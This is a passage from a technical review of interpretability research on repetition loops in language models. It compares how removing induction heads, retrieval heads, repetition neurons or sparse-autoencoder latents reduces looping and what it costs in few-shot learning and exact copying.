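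The controls make the exact size of the loss uncertain. Removing 100 random heads also did severe damage, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored zero after that removal. The base version of Llama did slightly worse after losing 25 random heads (0.46) than after losing 25 induction heads (0.54). Results varied widely between prompts, and Bajaj and colleagues did not take the random heads from the same layers as the induction heads.

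They report an average induction score of 0.31 across Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with little variation between heads. On a similar test of the same model, *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 0.023 outside a small group of 16 heads. This makes it less certain that the 50 heads in the letter test were the model's strongest induction heads. The large gap from the random control in both instruction-tuned models still suggests that these heads mattered for recall.

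### Names, addresses and answers from long documents

A retrieval head attends to the part of a long text that holds the needed information and helps bring it into the answer. Some retrieval heads are also induction heads, but researchers select them differently. Ma, Wang and their co-workers selected the 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that attended most strongly from a question to its answer in the text. Across all the model's heads, the strength of this attention correlated at 0.70 with the induction score.

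A later test used texts of 32,000 tokens. Some questions required finding a fact hidden among irrelevant material, some required following a value through a chain of variables, and others came from standard reading-comprehension sets. Removing the 16 heads lowered the model's score from 82.5 to 54.4 out of 100. Removing 16 random heads from the same layers instead gave a median score of 79.3 across 23 random sets. Removing 64 heads lowered the score to 7.1, compared with a median of 48.2 for random sets.

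This is the strongest evidence that the loss is specific to the chosen heads, because the controls are many random sets of heads matched by layer. It is less direct evidence about token induction heads. When Ma and colleagues removed 16 retrieval heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its score fell by a similar amount, from 71.5 to 44.1, but those heads attend to the matching word rather than the word after it. The overall score also combines several tasks, so it does not show how many wrong answers were near misses.

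*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) gives an example of a near miss. Ma and Okazaki zeroed about 40 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing those that attended most strongly to the tokens of a hidden answer while the model was writing them. They then asked the altered model for an introduction to a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, at No. 8 Wuke West Second Road. It shortened the company's name to "Chengdu", the name of the city, and the street to "Wuke Road". When the same number of other heads were removed instead, the model reproduced both correctly.

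Ma and Okazaki report that they saw lost names only after removing retrieval heads. In another of their examples, the model had to return a story's rating in a fixed format. It used the wrong field names when they removed retrieval heads, but it also failed when they removed other heads instead, ignoring the format and answering in ordinary sentences. That example is therefore weak evidence that retrieval heads have a special role in following formats.

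Similar heads matter when a document contains images. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed retrieval heads from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images. Its score fell from 48.2% to 5.7% on questions about long documents, and from 71.2% to 8.9% on questions about slide presentations. Removing random heads instead lowered the scores to 32.2% and 52.6%. In their retrieval tests, the altered model sometimes invented evidence and sometimes reported that the necessary information was missing. Reporting missing information is less harmful because it alerts the user that something went wrong.

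Li and colleagues disabled the heads both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote the answer. Disabling them only during writing did much less damage, which suggests that some retrieval happens during reading. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), which covers models trained to copy less, limits its head ablations to the last token because removing heads at every position would also disrupt the earlier step in which previous-token heads prepare information for induction.

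### Removing copying heads can cause repetition

In several of these experiments, removing induction heads made the model repeat itself more, although one might expect less repetition if these heads help to sustain loops. With 32 of its token induction heads removed, Pythia-6.9B wrote "English-French dictionary" on line after line instead of copying a list of English words. OLMo-2-7B alternated between "English to French" and "French to English" before moving on to other languages.

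Li and colleagues saw the same problem at a larger scale. They removed the top 5% of retrieval heads, or 58 heads, partly because removing 10% made the model much more likely to repeat a phrase or a few characters until it reached the output limit. Ma and Okazaki also found that removing too many heads led to incoherent repetition. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell below 10% once they removed more than 60 heads. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on, removing retrieval heads made answers longer and repetition more frequent.

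The letter-recall researchers found a possible clue in a separate test. They gave models 500 random words, then repeated one of them, and measured which word the models expected next. With 100 induction heads removed, Llama and the instruction-tuned Gemma gave more probability to repeating the current word. The removal had weakened the models' ability to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence, but they could still repeat the current word, which is all a single-word loop requires.

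These results don't show that losing copying heads in particular causes loops. Heavy damage of any kind might cause them, and neither Li and colleagues nor Ma and Okazaki report how often a model loops after losing the same large number of random heads. Still, a test of head removal as a cure for loops has to count any new loops that the removal causes, along with those it stops.

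## What does removing repetition neurons cost?

How much a model loses when its repetition neurons are removed depends mainly on how deep in the model they are. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 250 repetition neurons in the late layers lowered recall on patterned inputs (the share the model labels correctly) by 38 to 68 percentage points. Zeroing 250 in the middle layers lowered it by at most 7 points. Both interventions reduced loops, so Doan and colleagues recommend removing the middle-layer neurons to reduce loops while preserving few-shot learning. Their results support this for the tasks they tried, but they did not test exact copying directly.

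### Ranking neurons and switching them off

The ranking uses text that the model wrote itself. Hiraoka and Inui had each model pick ten tokens at random and then continue with the most likely token at every step. They kept 1,000 texts per model in which the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within a span of 100 tokens, and they took the phrase's second appearance as the start of the loop. Each neuron's score is

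score = (mean activation in the 30 tokens after the loop begins) − (mean activation in the 30 tokens before)

A neuron that averages 0.2 before the loop and 1.1 after it would score 0.9. Very few neurons have scores that stand out.

To test whether these neurons cause loops, Hiraoka and Inui ran a second experiment on four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 100 new texts that looped, set the top neurons to zero from the start of the loop, and let the model continue. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Zeroing random neurons did less. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem and leave the other 70% as an open question. It is better to read the 30% as the share this intervention can remove, because other components may take over when the neurons are off.

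One of Hiraoka and Inui's examples shows a possible drawback. Gemma-2B was listing things a person might love about their home, reached "The driveway?" and then repeated that question to the end. With 600 repetition neurons set to zero, it stopped repeating the question, but it also abandoned the list and continued in ordinary prose about what people like and dislike in a house. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that some of the neurons sustain the template "The ___?" and others the word "driveway". If so, zeroing all of them removes both the repeated word and a template the user may have wanted.

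Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a test for wider damage. It rises when a model gives less probability to the words that come next. Zeroing repetition neurons raised perplexity more than zeroing random ones did. The increase was moderate in the three English models and much larger in the Japanese model, perhaps because neurons that are active in Japanese loops have a different function in English. Because perplexity is an average over every word, an occasional failure to reproduce an exact string would barely change it.

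Zeroing the repetition neurons also stopped fewer loops in Gemma-7B than in the smaller Gemma-2B. In Gemma-7B, these neurons were mostly in the last layer.

### Five neurons in a translation model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "repetition neuron" at about the same time, in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*. They studied translations in which Llama-2-7B repeated a phrase until it reached the output limit, and they chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output rather than by their activity.

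1. For each neuron, they estimated how much it contributed to the probability of the phrase at its second appearance. They did this by raising the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adding up the effects.
2. They made the same estimate for the phrase's first appearance, when writing it was still correct.
3. They took the top 300 neurons for the second appearance and discarded any that were also in the top 300 for the first.
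4. They zeroed the five highest-ranked neurons that remained.

The third step is meant to protect neurons that simply help the model write that phrase.

For Chinese to English, removing the five neurons reduced looping translations by only 8.6%. Removing only neurons that the method had picked out in different language pairs increased the reduction to 25.7%. Across the four translation directions, removing these shared neurons reduced loops by 19% to 39%. BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human translation, changed by less than 1% of its value.

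These percentages come from few loops. The published rates and test sizes imply that the 39% reduction for German to English was a fall from about five looping translations to three. The evidence for English to Chinese is firmer, since loops fell from about 182 to 147. The steady BLEU score is more informative, because nearly all the translations were free of loops before the edit, so any general damage to them would have lowered the score. But BLEU could easily miss errors in names and numbers, which make up a small part of most sentences.

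Another edit in the same study made loops more common. To keep the model from answering in the wrong language, Wang and colleagues added a vector summarizing the translation task to its activations. In Chinese-to-English translation with one example in the prompt, the share of outputs that looped rose from 0.35% to about 2%.

### Early, middle and late layers

Neither of those studies tested few-shot learning with arbitrary labels, the task that removing induction heads had damaged most. Doan and colleagues tested it in Llama-3.1-8B, using Hiraoka and Inui's ranking to choose which neurons to remove. They zeroed up to 250 neurons, about one in every 1,800 in the model, in either the first, middle or last fifth of the layers.

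The five tasks followed Crosbie and Shutova's design, with ten "Foo" and "Bar" examples in each prompt. Three tasks used strings of letters, which were either patterned or random. The patterned strings alternated, were mirrored or ended in a repeated letter (V D D D). In the other two tasks, the pattern was a fruit followed by an animal, or a vegetable followed by a vehicle. Unlike Crosbie and Shutova, Doan and colleagues drew the unpatterned words from four different pairings, so the model had no single pattern to learn for that class.

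The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. It includes a separate experiment that zeroed the 31 heads (3%) with the highest induction scores.

| Task | Middle neurons, patterned | Middle neurons, unpatterned | Late neurons, patterned | Late neurons, unpatterned | Induction heads, patterned | Induction heads, unpatterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | −3.8 | +2.7 | −43.4 | +21.8 | −76.7 | +14.5 |
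| Repeated letter | −2.2 | +2.9 | −55.9 | +24.7 | −77.1 | +18.7 |
| Mirrored letters | −7.0 | +6.6 | −68.0 | +42.6 | −75.4 | +37.9 |
| Fruit, animal | −1.5 | +0.4 | −38.0 | +4.7 | −53.1 | +3.2 |
| Vegetable, vehicle | −5.2 | +2.4 | −59.3 | +21.3 | −63.2 | +18.3 |

Removing early neurons lowered recall on patterned inputs by less than 2 points. With five examples instead of ten, removing the middle neurons again had little effect (5 points at most), and removing the late ones had a large effect (36 to 65 points).

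Hiraoka and Inui suggested that repetition neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer reproduce it. If the late neurons depended on the middle ones for detection, removing the middle ones should have hurt recall too. Doan and colleagues propose that later layers can make up for the loss in these tasks, where the prompt already contains many repeated patterns.

The difference may also come partly from comparing strong repetition neurons with weak ones. Repetition neurons are concentrated in the late layers, so the top 250 there probably have higher scores than the top 250 in the middle layers. Matching the two sets by score would separate the effect of depth from the effect of strength.

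### How much of the loss is a change of label

Recall on one class can fall without the model getting any worse at telling the classes apart. A model that answered "Bar" every time would get every patterned string wrong and every unpatterned one right, while a model that guessed at random would score 50% on each class. Both have a balanced accuracy (the average of the two recalls) of 50%.

Removing the induction heads in the alternating-letters task changed recall by −76.7 points on patterned strings and +14.5 on unpatterned ones. The change in balanced accuracy was therefore

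(−76.7 + 14.5) / 2 = −31.1 points

The test had 500 patterned strings and 500 unpatterned ones. The altered model got about 384 fewer of the patterned strings right and about 73 more of the unpatterned ones right, for a net loss of about 311 correct answers in 1,000.

The same two numbers show how the model's choice of label shifted. If every answer was either "Foo" or "Bar", the share of "Foo" answers changed by

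(−76.7 − 14.5) / 2 = −45.6 points

The 76.7-point loss is the sum of a 31.1-point fall in balanced accuracy and a 45.6-point shift from "Foo" to "Bar". This split is approximate because some answers may have been neither label. Doan and colleagues did see broken output when they removed more heads.

Removing the neurons still severely damages the model's ability to tell patterned strings from unpatterned ones. Its recall on patterned strings was at most 23.3% after the removal, so even with perfect recall on unpatterned strings, its balanced accuracy would have been at most about 62%.

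The late neurons look less important when measured by balanced accuracy. Removing them lowered it by 11 to 19 points, depending on the task, compared with 19 to 31 points for the heads. In the mirrored-letters task, recall fell by 68 points on patterned strings but rose by 42.6 points on the others, so balanced accuracy fell by only 12.7 points. Removing middle neurons never lowered balanced accuracy by more than 1.4 points, which is better evidence for the middle-layer proposal than the recall figures alone.

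Doan and colleagues treat the gain on unpatterned inputs as a benefit, arguing that without these neurons the model is less biased towards finding repetition. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) provide independent support for the idea that some neurons make a model copy too readily. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, they found that pruning neurons of this kind improved the model's internal summary of the task.

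But the same numbers would result if the late neurons simply raised the score of the token "Foo", which stands for the patterned class in every sample prompt that Doan and colleagues print. This is plausible because late neurons act almost directly on the output scores. One of the sample prompts also has four "Foo" examples and only one "Bar", which could push the intact model towards "Foo". Swapping the two labels in half of the prompts would show whether the neurons respond to patterns or favour one word.

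### Ten heads, thirty-one heads or three?

Performance collapses when 3% of heads, or 31, are removed. The paper's main text gives the threshold as three or more heads, with recall falling by about 75 points on the letter tasks, but the losses it reports for three heads match the appendix rows for 3% of heads. The paper's conclusion also places the collapse at 3% and describes the damage from removing 1% as modest.

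Removing 1%, about ten induction heads, sharply lowers recall on unpatterned strings but not on patterned ones. In the letter tasks, recall changed by between −2.5 and +5.2 points on patterned inputs and fell by 38 to 47 points on unpatterned strings. Removing the same number of random heads lowered recall on unpatterned strings by less than 5 points. Balanced accuracy therefore fell by 16 to 23 points when the induction heads were removed, a loss that tests on patterned inputs alone would miss.

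The direction of the error also changed with the number of heads removed. Without the top ten heads, the model labeled too many random strings "Foo", but without the top 31, it labeled too many patterned strings "Bar". Scoring only one class could therefore make either removal look harmless, depending on which class was scored.

Doan and colleagues report that when they removed heads from Qwen2.5-7B, its recall on unpatterned inputs moved in the opposite direction to Llama-3.1-8B's, and that it declined more smoothly. The older Llama-2-13B behaved much like Llama-3.1-8B.

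It is also slightly unclear which heads Doan and colleagues removed. They define the induction score once as attention to the token that should come next, and elsewhere as attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token. The second definition fits what Hiraoka and Inui call a "self-finding head", which they count separately from induction heads. This may only be loose wording, because Doan and colleagues otherwise follow Crosbie and Shutova's procedure.

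### Removing heads and neurons together

Removing the 31 heads and the 250 late neurons together did more damage than removing either group alone. Recall on patterned inputs fell by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks, and by as much as 96. Removing the same numbers of random heads and neurons had almost no effect.

A fall of 96 points means the model almost never answered "Foo" to a patterned string. Guessing would have been right half the time, so a loss of information cannot explain the whole fall. The model must also have developed a strong preference for "Bar" or stopped giving either label.

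Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect the repeated structure and activate repetition neurons, which then promote the repeated output. The joint result is compatible with this, but it would also fit if the heads and neurons contributed separately. A more direct test would remove the heads and measure whether the late neurons became less active. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence rests only on changes in performance and that tracing activations would help confirm the roles they propose.

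Hiraoka and Inui found that repetition neurons and induction heads peaked in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but they found no strong alignment in Pythia-2.8B or Llama-3.2-3B. This is limited evidence that the two are closely connected.

### What happened to the loops

Doan and colleagues also repeated Hiraoka and Inui's loop experiment. They removed neurons or heads at the point where each of 100 texts began to loop, then counted how many still looped.

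Removing late neurons reduced the number of loops by up to 40%. Removing the top 3% of induction heads reduced it sharply, but removing a larger share made loops more common again. Removing random heads also stopped some loops, because a model that always picks the most likely token leaves a loop as soon as any disturbance makes a different token the most likely. This may also explain some of the effect of removing induction heads.

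The result that matters most to the proposal is how much removing the middle-layer neurons reduces repetition. Doan and colleagues call this reduction substantial but show its size only in a graph. The figure in their text, up to 40%, is for the late layers, so it should not be quoted as the benefit of removing middle-layer neurons, which harms the model less.

The count also depends on Hiraoka and Inui's narrow definition of a loop, which requires the same ten tokens to recur. The list of constellations in which Gemma 4 E2B repeated "Volans" probably would not qualify, because the entry number changed each time. Removing neurons chosen by this definition may do little to prevent loops in numbered lists, tables or code with a changing index.

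### Sentiment and translation

Doan and colleagues then tested their proposal on two ordinary tasks. The first was to classify 1,000 excerpts from film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". With five examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.889 on F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1. Removing the middle neurons raised the score to 0.896. Removing the late ones lowered it to 0.857, whereas removing random late neurons raised it to 0.901. Without examples, no removal changed the score by more than 0.004.

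Sentiment classification with natural labels is a mild test, since even removing induction heads had barely affected it. That makes the loss from removing the late neurons more surprising. The loss appeared only when the prompt contained examples, which suggests that the removal interfered with how the model used those examples.

The second task was translation into English from Czech, German and Chinese, with 1,050 samples. Each table cell gives the changes in BLEU points after removing 250 neurons, for the three source languages in that order.

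| Model and prompt | Without middle neurons | Without late neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | −0.8, +0.2, +0.0 | −12.0, −6.7, −5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five examples | −0.6, −0.2, −0.2 | −4.0, −3.6, −8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | +1.0, +0.4, +0.6 | +0.7, +2.9, +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five examples | −0.5, +0.4, +0.4 | −0.5, −0.6, +0.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, no examples | +1.0, −0.5, +1.7 | +0.8, −0.0, +0.9 |
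| Llama-2-13B, five examples | +0.0, −0.2, −0.5 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.8 |

Removing middle neurons never lowered BLEU by a full point in any of the three models. This is the most reassuring result for the proposal because it holds across models and the task requires writing whole sentences.

Removing late neurons caused large losses only in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Doan and colleagues studied most. In Qwen2.5-7B without examples in the prompt, removing them improved translation in all three directions. So translation does not always follow the rule that removing late neurons hurts performance a lot and removing middle neurons hurts it little.

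They also state that removing middle neurons reduced unwanted repetition in the translations, but the published scores do not show this for Llama-3.1-8B. The nearest measure is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences, which should rise if the output becomes less repetitive. It fell by 0.003 to 0.005 in every test, too little to be good evidence that repetition either increased or decreased.

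Removing late neurons lowered the same ratio by up to 0.07 in Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that the model's translations became more repetitive, although longer translations could also lower the ratio. In Qwen2.5-7B without examples, the ratio rose by 0.105 for German and 0.083 for Chinese. BLEU also improved most in these two languages, so the removal may have stopped some loops. A count of looping translations, like the one Wang and colleagues reported, would have shown whether looping increased in Llama and decreased in Qwen.

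### Does removing the middle neurons resolve the trade-off?

Llama-3.1-8B largely kept its ability to follow labelling patterns when its repetition neurons were removed. Its balanced accuracy hardly changed on five tasks with arbitrary labels, the tasks for which induction heads matter most. It is less certain whether removing these neurons is a practical solution to repetition, because the tests of harms and benefits differ in several ways.

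In the loop experiment, the neurons stayed on until the loop began. The classification prompts contain no loop, so in that test the neurons must have been off either from the start or only during the answer. To get the measured reduction in loops, an engineer would need software that detects when a phrase appears a second time and then switches the neurons off. The experiment does not show whether leaving them off permanently would prevent more loops or fewer.

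The loop experiment also used only texts that contained a loop before the intervention, so it did not test whether the intervention causes loops in texts that had none.

The larger omission in these tests is exact copying. The pattern tasks require only a label. Translation sometimes requires copying a name or a number, but one wrong digit in a long sentence has little effect on BLEU. A model could pass all of these tests and still miscopy order number 7K-40318 as 7K-40381.

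Removing repetition neurons might impair useful copying, because the ranking selects neurons that become more active while the model's output matches earlier text, which also happens when the model quotes a passage or reuses a variable name. Later layers may be able to compensate when the model has to choose between "Foo" and "Bar", where a rough sense of the pattern is enough, but copying a 14-character code requires the right token at every step. Zeroing the same 250 middle neurons while Llama-3.1-8B copies random strings would show whether later layers can compensate there too.

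## What does suppressing repetition latents cost?

The effect of suppressing repetition latents on a model's other abilities is mostly unknown. Yao and colleagues made list answers less repetitive by suppressing about ten latents in a single layer, but they did not test few-shot learning or exact copying. The closest experiments removed latents that help a model copy, but did not count loops. Removing five of these latents from Gemma-2-2B lowered accuracy on a one-word copying task from 100% to 65%. Removing nine latents tied to a task with arbitrary labels lowered accuracy on that task to 18%.

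### Choosing the layers and the latents

Each layer has thousands of latents, so Yao and colleagues first looked for the layers that push hardest towards repetition. They wrote eight prompts full of repeated words. One ends "school is a school is a", and they compared the repeating next word, "school", with an alternative, "place". For each layer they computed

contribution = *r* · (*u*₁ − *u*₂)

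where *r* is the residual stream at that layer, *u*₁ is the direction that favours the repeating word and *u*₂ is the direction that favours the alternative. They describe the strongest layers as intermediate and final ones. The six they went on to search are all in the last third of their models: layers 9 and 11 in GPT2-small, 22 and 24 in Gemma-2-2B, and 24 and 29 in Llama-3.1-8B. Late layers are also where removing repetition neurons did most harm in Llama-3.1-8B.

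They then turned up each latent in these layers, one at a time, by adding twice the latent's direction to the activation vector (steering with λ = 2). If the steered model's answers had a repeat score of at least 0.4, they called the latent a repetition latent. They used three types of question: enumeration ("List countries with monarchies"), harder academic and simple factual. Each layer had 10 to 14 repetition latents for each type.

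To suppress a latent, they set its activation to 0.01, which they preferred to zero or a negative value. If *f* is the latent's current activation, this changes *x* to

*x* + (0.01 − *f*)*d*

The edit changes almost nothing at tokens where the latent is already inactive, so it disturbs the model less than pushing every token in the opposite direction.

### What the repeat score counts

The paper gives a weighted formula for the score, but the values printed beside its sample answers match a simpler count, the share of words that have already appeared:

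repeat score = 1 − (distinct words / total words)

One 31-word sample answer about the location of the Vatican scores 5/31, or 0.16, because five of its words are repeats of "is", "the" and "of". A score near 0.2 is therefore normal for short prose and does not mean that a fifth of the text is a loop.

The score catches some loops that the stricter definition used for repetition neurons would miss. The 41 constellation entries that all read "Volans" would score about 0.49, even though the entry numbers change. But two correct lines of code, `total = total + price` and `total = total + tax`, contain ten words and symbols, of which only five are distinct, so they score 0.5, slightly more than the loop. Quoting a passage from its own answer or correctly reusing a variable name raises a model's score just as getting stuck in a loop does.

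The 0.4 threshold came from people judging 100 pairs of texts. In one published example, the altered model wrote the same two sentences of pleading twice in a row. That text scored 0.35 and was judged not repetitive, so the threshold allows some repetition that many readers would object to.

### Lists improved, and other answers had little to improve

The table shows the average repeat score that Yao and colleagues measured before and after suppressing all the repetition latents in one layer.

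| Model and layer | Enumeration questions | Academic questions | Simple factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, layer 9 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.18 → 0.17 |
| GPT2-small, layer 11 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.19 → 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.19 → 0.17 |
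| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 → 0.18 | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.15 → 0.14 |

Suppression brought most of the list answers down to about the level of ordinary prose. The other answers were already near that level, so they barely changed. Partial suppression had less predictable effects. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, suppressing the most influential tenth of the latents (about one latent) raised the score on enumeration questions from 0.29 to 0.36.

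These are averages, so they do not show how many answers looped. The experiment also did not suppress random latents as a control, although any disturbance can knock a model out of a loop. Yao and colleagues did use a control when they turned latents up, and it hardly changed the scores. But that result was likely, because they drew the control from "common" latents, which by definition had scored below 0.4 in the same kind of test.

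### Is performance unharmed?

Yao and colleagues state that suppression does not harm performance. Their main evidence is perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable. The table compares the suppressed model with the unaltered model, which chooses the most likely token at each step.

| Model | Enumeration questions | Academic questions | Simple factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 8.70 → 23.14 | 8.70 → 14.53 | 7.41 → 22.51 |
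| Gemma-2-2B | 8.53 → 17.23 | 54.14 → 8.84 | 5.02 → 14.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.72 → 10.39 | 14.62 → 11.17 | 4.98 → 3.97 |

Perplexity fell in Llama-3.1-8B, rose in GPT2-small and moved both ways in Gemma-2-2B. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether suppression harmed the models. They vary with the method of choosing tokens, so they must have been measured on the text each model wrote and not on a fixed set of articles like the one Hiraoka and Inui used. Loops are very predictable, so a model that stops looping will tend to have a higher perplexity even if nothing is wrong with it. That could explain why perplexity doubled in Gemma-2-2B on enumeration questions. It explains less well why perplexity nearly tripled on simple factual questions, where there was little repetition to remove.

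After suppression, repeat scores are much lower in this same set of results than in the first set. All three models score 0.13 on enumeration questions, compared with 0.18 to 0.25 in the first set. The unaltered models score about the same in both sets, so a change of scale or questions probably didn't cause the gap. The paper does not explain it. Suppressing both layers at once might produce it, and so might drawing tokens at random. Top-k sampling, which draws from the few most likely tokens, scored 0.14 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.13 in GPT2-small with no latents suppressed. The reductions reported in this second set also look larger than they would against the unaltered models, because they are measured from the worst of four other methods. Llama-3.1-8B's reduction of 0.41 on academic questions is measured from a search method that scored 0.52. Measured from the unaltered model's 0.21, the reduction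 is 0.10.

The other evidence comes from two case studies in Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, Yao and colleagues suppressed ten latents associated with names and asked the model three questions. One asked for names beginning with A and offered Alice, Ann and Andrew as a start. The unaltered model cycled through six names, five of them new. Suppression improved the repeat score from 0.62 to 0.13, but the model added only one new name, Anna, and then asked the user to send more. The other two answers were better after suppression. One now gave the location of the Golden Gate Bridge, which the unaltered model had left out.

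In the second case study, the model still knew where the Vatican was after six latents related to Rome and the Vatican were suppressed. The repeat score fell from 0.22 to 0.16 because the text scored before suppression included the question and the text scored afterward did not. Without the question, the unaltered answer scores 0.15.

Four answers are too few to show much about general ability. The case studies also do not test the same intervention as the main results, because none of the latents they suppress appears in the paper's Appendix C, which is meant to list every repetition latent.

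A sample from GPT2-small shows that a bad answer can get a better score. When asked for famous English songs, the model repeated "The Godfather". With the latents suppressed, its answer was more varied but included an invented 1975 recording of "Gone With the Wind" by Eminem. GPT2-small also invented songs before the edit, so suppression did not introduce this problem, but the answer still counts as a success under the score.

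### Names, dates and variable names

The latents that turned up for more than one type of question were mostly active on names, times and mathematics. Some of the others relate more closely to text that must be copied exactly. For example, the published description of one latent in GPT2-small is "numerical codes or identifiers", and that of one in Gemma-2-2B is "variable naming conventions". If these latents help the model write such strings, suppressing them could cause errors in order numbers and code.

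A description of the text that activates a latent does not prove that the latent helps produce that text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored latents on the text that activates them and on the words they promote when turned up, and found that they rarely score high on both. A latent that is active on names may therefore do little to produce them.

Their work also raises doubts about whether all these latents are specific to repetition. One latent in Gemma 2 promotes words for hair. At a moderate strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a high strength it wrote "hair" over and over. Yao and colleagues have a similar example, a latent active on phrases about time, which made Gemma-2-2B repeat "period" and passed their test with a score of 0.54. Some repetition latents may be ordinary latents that promote a particular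 word and were amplified too much. Suppressing one of those would make the word less likely but would not change the model's tendency to repeat. The lists of latents fit this suspicion, because they depend heavily on the questions. In layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, only two latents turned up for all three types.

Using the same strength for every latent makes such errors more likely. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tuned the strength for each latent separately because they did not expect one value to suit all of them. Another safeguard is to select latents by the effect of switching them off. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) switched off one latent at a time in models that write chest X-ray reports, and marked a latent for suppression only if clinical errors fell. The same test could be applied to repetition latents by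 counting loops and copying errors together.

### Removing the latents that support copying

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, came closer to measuring what a model loses without its copying latents. They gave Gemma-2-2B strings of random words in which a short sequence appeared twice, and the model had to supply the word that followed the first appearance, as an induction head does. A second task assigned an arbitrary label to each set of trigger words. For example, "produce" and "smell" together meant "find". A third task used rules about invented words, and a fourth was translation with examples.

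For each task, they picked the latents in one middle layer that were active on at least 90% of correctly answered prompts, then removed them at the last position before the answer. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy after the removal, on prompts the intact model got right. The figure in parentheses is the average accuracy after removing random sets of latents instead, over 20 sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the latents were active. The three autoencoders differ in how they keep most latents inactive.

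| Task | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the next random word | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Give an arbitrary label | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| Apply a rule with invented words | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
| Translate a word | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

Removing only four or five latents caused the copying losses, and the controls are good. Performance fell more on the labelling and rule tasks, but Hoang and colleagues removed more latents for those, between 9 and 78, so the rows can't be used to rank the tasks by fragility.

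In the same model and layer, copying fell by 4 points with one autoencoder and by about 35 with the others. A small loss may therefore mean that the chosen latents captured only part of the mechanism, and suppressing so little of it will usually look harmless.

Copying and labelling also share latents. Judging by the overlap Hoang and colleagues report for the TopK autoencoder, four of the five copying latents are among the nine for arbitrary labels. Suppressing latents to reduce copying could therefore also damage few-shot learning. For each task, Hoang and colleagues removed only that task's own latents, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

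Damage was harder to cause and less widespread in a study of more familiar tasks. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, removed latents from Gemma-1 2B while it did tasks such as finding antonyms and translating. They had to remove several hundred to cause a large loss, and the damage was mostly limited to the target task and closely related ones. But they had adjusted their measure to give less weight to copying, which otherwise dominated the last example in a prompt. Their result is therefore reassuring about removing latents that represent a task, but provides little evidence about removing latents that copy.

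None of these studies measured loops and exact copying under the same suppression.

### A developer that decided against suppression

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), who develop the Qwen models, looked for latents in Qwen3-8B that were more active at a token's last occurrence in a loop than at its first. Comparing occurrences of the same token avoids picking out latents that are merely tied to a particular word. Suppressing these latents reduced repetition, and turning them up caused it.

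The latents active in loops were also strongly active when a user asked the model to repeat a request before answering, and when the model restated the options in a multiple-choice question. The researchers had expected loops and normal repetition to involve different latents. They had already used training to suppress latents that made models slip into the wrong language, but they chose not to do the same for loops because it might damage normal repetition. They did not measure whether it would.

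Instead, they used the latents to produce bad examples during reinforcement learning. They turned the latents up in one of each group of sampled answers, so that the model was likely to loop and could learn from the low reward. Looping fell to a very low level in three models, much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores on multilingual mathematics problems rose by 2 to 6 points. Scores on following explicit instructions fell by 0.7 to 2.1 points, although ordinary reinforcement learning also lowered them in two of the three models. They did not separately test whether the models could still repeat a request word for word.

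## Do loops and useful copying rely on the same components?

Loops and useful copying share some components, but a loop probably does not use them from the start. In small Pythia models, a loop that arises by itself begins with many attention heads active across the network. The few heads that do most of the copying when a prompt requires it seem to become active about two repetitions of the phrase later. The evidence for this order comes from observing heads, not from removing them. Removing GPT-2's induction heads made its text more repetitive, which is compatible with this order because at least some repetition must come from other components.

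An intervention can suppress loops without weakening useful copying only if the two differ in which components they use or when they use them. The Qwen developers found latents that were strongly active both in loops and when a user asked the model to repeat a request. If every component behaved this way at every step, switching any of them off would weaken both loops and useful copying.

### The same repetition for two different reasons

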